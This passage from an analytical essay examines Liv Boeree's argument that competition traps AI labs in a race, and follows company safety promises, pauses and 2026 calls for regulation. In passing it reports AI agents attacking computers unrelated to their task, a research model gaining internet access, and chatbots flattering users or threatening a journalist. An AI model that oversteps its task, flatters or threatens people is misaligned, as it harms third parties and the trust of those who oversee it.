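In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described another way to lower that cost. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he wrote, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reported that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but the evidence comes from the head of a company that benefits from the claim. The method also covers only practices that recruits know and care about. Amodei acknowledged that it works best for the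 leading company, but that a company speeds up the whole field by getting ahead.

### If only some companies stop

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, Boeree said that the West could stop only the companies within its reach, that these were the good ones, and that stopping them would make the others even more likely to build AGI first. A few minutes later, she agreed with Fridman that buying time was good and said she favoured anything that "slows everything down".

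These statements are consistent if everyone slows down. If only some companies do, the outcome depends largely on how far ahead they are. A company with a six-month lead could stop for three months and still be in front, but if it stopped for several years, those that continued would probably overtake it.

The value of a pause also depends on what researchers can do with the time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers now need to study. He compared studying those models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now, before models become critically powerful, could greatly reduce the risk.

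### What became of the promises

Some companies had already made promises by the time of the TED talk. Topol recalled that Boeree gave OpenAI credit for putting 20% of its resources into alignment and also mentioned Anthropic and DeepMind, but warned that the promises were still just words.

OpenAI's July 2023 promise was narrower than Topol described. The company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years by a new team studying how to control AI much smarter than people. That amount would have become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more computing power.

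The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received the promised 20%. Outsiders couldn't check how much the team was getting, so OpenAI could fall short without them noticing at first. It isn't clear that competition caused the shortfall, but the episode shows that a promise gives little protection if outsiders can't check whether it's being kept.

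Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 came closer to what Boeree was asking for. The company committed to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures hadn't kept up, even if its rivals carried on. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. That November, The Next Web reported that the organisers of a statement against the company had cited this decision.

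One would expect such a change from Boeree's argument, because a promise to stop alone becomes harder to keep as the race speeds up. The change shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise around the time when keeping it might start to hurt the company. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's leaders had no choice.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

During 2026, people inside the companies increasingly asked for rules that would apply to everyone. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the measures safety advocates had concentrated on, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, had seemed to be all that was possible but were not enough. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated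 AI development. They would have had less reason to go to the government if they had expected their employers to slow down alone.

OpenAI did briefly pause some of its work on its own. Axios reported in August that the company was pausing some reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Leaders can evidently halt work when something goes wrong. But a company falls only slightly behind in two weeks, so these pauses are weak evidence that it could hold back for a year while its rivals continued.

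In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of AI agents in an incident involving OpenAI had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to the only one it could take alone, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Another step was for companies in democratic countries to adopt common limits, some of which would need government support for legal reasons. The remaining step was an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

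The evaluators could show rivals whether Anthropic was keeping an agreement, though they wouldn't slow the company down by themselves. Amodei wrote in November that they had begun work.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

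In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. It would also limit how fast AI could be used to build more powerful AI, with developers waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. He still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, a worry close to the one Boeree raised in 2022. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and by early December Congress had passed no such law.

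Rules like these would let a company slow down without falling behind, so a leader caught in Boeree's trap would want them. A leader hoping to protect a lead might want some of them too, since the cost of assessments and testing would burden smaller rivals most. The waiting period is harder to explain by that motive, because it would hold back the companies with the strongest models first.

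## How did audiences respond, and where did the argument go next?

The YouTube version of Win-Win's *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism* (2023) went online on 30 March 2023 and had at least 265,987 views by July 2025. That is a lot for a ninety-minute discussion of economic incentives, but it gives only a rough idea of how many people the argument reached and doesn't show how many it persuaded. Some viewers will have left after a few minutes, and others will have come for Schmachtenberger. The figure also leaves out the TED talk, which TED distributed to people who may never have heard of either of them.

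The other signs of public interest are known only from Boeree's own account. She has said that she gained followers by speaking out against beauty filters, and that strangers email her their solutions to Moloch. If she is right about the followers, candour helped her in a competition where it was supposed to be a disadvantage. But she already had an audience from poker, and an unknown influencer might not have done so well.

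### What interviewers made of it

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, Fridman said he suspected that people find predictions of doom attractive. Boeree replied that such talk risks becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy but also makes people aware of the problem.

Her worry applies to the race argument too. In an assurance game, a speaker who warns of a race could start one by convincing both labs that everyone is racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the warning does no such harm because the labs would rush anyway. In either game, the warning might persuade voters to demand rules.

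Greenberg asked on Clearer Thinking which harms fall outside Moloch, and Boeree excluded intentional sadism. A sadist wants the harm itself, whereas a competitor in a Moloch trap accepts harm to keep up. Many other harms also fall outside it. A company with no rivals can still release a dangerous system out of greed or carelessness, and a company can race because its leaders have misjudged their own interests, as Grace thinks some have. Changing the incentives between companies wouldn't fix the first problem and might not be needed to fix the second.

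Topol called the framing of AI as a Moloch trap exceedingly important, though he also raised LeCun's and Ng's doubts with Boeree. Hosts tend to invite guests whose ideas already interest them, so his enthusiasm is poor evidence of what a wider audience thought.

### Specialists and critics

When Boeree shared the TED talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, only two commenters assessed it. One liked the talk and loved her boots. The other, the alignment researcher who doubted that willing leaders would be free to act, found the rest of the talk "super solid". Most of the other comments were about finding the video and a transcript. Boeree had worked with the effective altruism movement since 2014, so this was a friendly audience, and two comments are too few to represent specialists.

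Published criticism that names Boeree is hard to find, even from people who want AI to develop faster. Grace's argument that the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma challenges Boeree's reasoning more seriously than anything in the forum thread, but Grace published it almost a year before the TED talk. Much of the public disagreement Boeree has faced came from guests on her own podcast.

### The Win-Win podcast

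On 2 November 2023, Clearer Thinking's guest note described the Win-Win podcast as newly launched. Boeree later counted the March conversation with Schmachtenberger as its first episode. In *Win-Win with Liv Boeree*, she sums up the show's approach as "Don't hate the players, change the game!" Most episodes are interviews lasting one to two and a half hours, some of them in front of an audience or with Igor Kurganov as co-host. Guests have included politicians, a demographer and a campaigner against factory farming.

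AI has taken up more of the show over time. The show released nineteen episodes between March 2025 and April 2026. Three of the first nine refer to AI in their titles, compared with seven of the last ten.

In May 2025, Boeree interviewed Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The episode made the case against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. They discussed why the market can't manage the risks by itself and whether governments should regulate computing power. This goes further than Boeree's TED talk, where she saw great benefits in getting AGI right.

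Two other guests gave her reasons to reconsider how much there is to win. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who resigned from OpenAI, discussed war games in which players act out the development of superintelligence. Many of these games end with one person taking over the world. The economist Tyler Cowen, who appeared in January 2026, thinks people and institutions will be slow to adopt AI, and that this matters more than how capable the systems are. If he is right, a company that gets ahead may gain much less than it hopes.

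The size of the prize can change which game the labs are playing. In the two-lab example, a lab gains by rushing against a careful rival whenever D is less than one and a half times the prize. With D at 20 and a prize of 10, the labs are in an assurance game, but doubling the prize puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. With D at 10, halving the prize moves them from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. So if Kokotajlo's war games are realistic, Boeree's trap is harder to escape, while slow adoption makes it easier. But labs act on the prize they expect, so a lab that wrongly expects to win everything will rush just as hard as one that is right.

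Cowen also told Boeree and Kurganov that people who discuss AI risk pay too little attention to markets. The general argument is that investors have money at stake, so if they expected a catastrophe, prices ought to reflect it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks disaster is likely and close, but a weaker one to Boeree's argument about incentives, because a share price reflects what a company will earn and mostly leaves out harm to outsiders. Investors also have little reason to bet on the end of the world, since they couldn't spend the winnings.

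Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, questioned the goal of controlling AI at all. In September 2025 he argued that attempts to fix an AI's values in advance will fail, and that superintelligence should emerge as a society of diverse AIs that learn to care about people and each other. This need not conflict with Boeree's view that more competitors bring more danger, because she was referring to companies, and one careful company could build many AI systems.

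The podcast's most direct test of her ideas came on 1 April 2026, in what Boeree called an anti-debate. Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, discussed whether governments or markets should control AI. They began with an ordinary debate. Each then had to make the best case for the other's view and attack his own. Finally, they spent about 26 of the 86 minutes looking for a synthesis. Stephanie Lepp, a producer, devised the format, which, like the Win-Win figure, combines a contest with cooperation. Two guests can behave this way more easily than two companies can, because neither guest loses customers by conceding a point.

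In *Anti-Debate*, Boeree (2026) asked Effective Altruism Forum readers whom they found more compelling and what they thought of the format. The post received ten points and, at least at first, no comments.

Boeree's own incentives changed in February 2026, when she released the channel's first paid partnership. The episode was a collaboration with Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's data science platform, about a project that tests language models on games such as poker. Boeree told her audience that the views were her own but that she had a direct financial incentive. By her own reasoning, money from one of the competitors gives a commentator a reason to go easy on it, though one disclosed episode doesn't show that she did.

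### The Last Invention

In November 2025, Boeree made the race argument again on The Last Invention, a podcast series about AI. *The Scouts* (Mills, Warner and colleagues, 2025) presented her and the philosopher William MacAskill as "AI scouts", who think that humanity could benefit from superintelligence but has to prepare for it. Boeree said she was extremely concerned that the world was on a "lose-lose path" that could lead to institutional collapse or even extinction. But she still thought people might need greater intelligence to solve problems such as climate change, much as she had told Fridman in 2022. MacAskill added that if superintelligence were delayed for years or decades, people would die whom better medicine could have saved, whereas Boeree had favoured slowing down in 2022.

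She had become more specific about the companies. She said she knew a couple of leaders at AI labs who would like to spend longer on testing, and other employees embarrassed by their companies' mistakes. But a lab that delays a release may lose engineers who want to work on the best products. Amodei describes nearly the reverse among Anthropic's recruits, and both may be right about different engineers.

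Her examples of failures from hurried releases included ChatGPT's excessive flattery of its users and Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's chatbot that threatened a journalist. She accepted that such failures had done fairly limited damage so far. She worried about what similar mistakes would do in two years, once the models were more persuasive and could act on the internet without supervision.

The larger change was in how she talked about China. She said she would rather the United States won the race if there were no other option, because Western values of personal freedom and self-determination are closer to her own. But the race terrified her, and she doubted anybody could win it under current conditions. She advised exhausting diplomacy first. She said nobody seemed to be trying it, at least in public, and that hawkish talk about China was making things worse. She again cited cuts in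 nuclear weapons as evidence that rivals can cooperate.

In her TED talk, Boeree appealed mainly to company leaders. By 2025 she was asking governments to negotiate, though partly because the interviewer, Andy Mills, had asked what the United States should do. Her view of the trap itself had hardly changed. In early 2026 she mostly hosted other people's arguments about AI. All of this came before the employees' open letter in July and Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, so we can't tell from it what she thinks of the measures they proposed.

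The same episode contained evidence that casts doubt on one of her ways out, which is to make the players see the trap. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, read out a 2017 Asilomar principle asking AI developers to cooperate so that they wouldn't cut corners on safety. Altman and Amodei were among the signatories of the principles. Tegmark said that the race had since compromised nearly all the principles. The signatories understood the danger years before ChatGPT, but their companies raced anyway. However, the principles had no inspections or penalties, and Boeree never claimed that understanding alone would be enough to escape every trap.

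*Transcript Metaphor Audit* (2026), an analysis of the episode by Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro model, objects that talk of Moloch "dissolves accountability". It argues that the metaphor presents decisions made at OpenAI and Google as a trap that has caught all of humanity. Since a language model wrote this, it isn't evidence that any critic holds the view, but the objection is reasonable because an executive who wants to rush can use the trap as an excuse.

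Boeree had partly answered it in the interview. She said pressure should fall on the people with the most power, but that they deserve some sympathy because they face a real dilemma.
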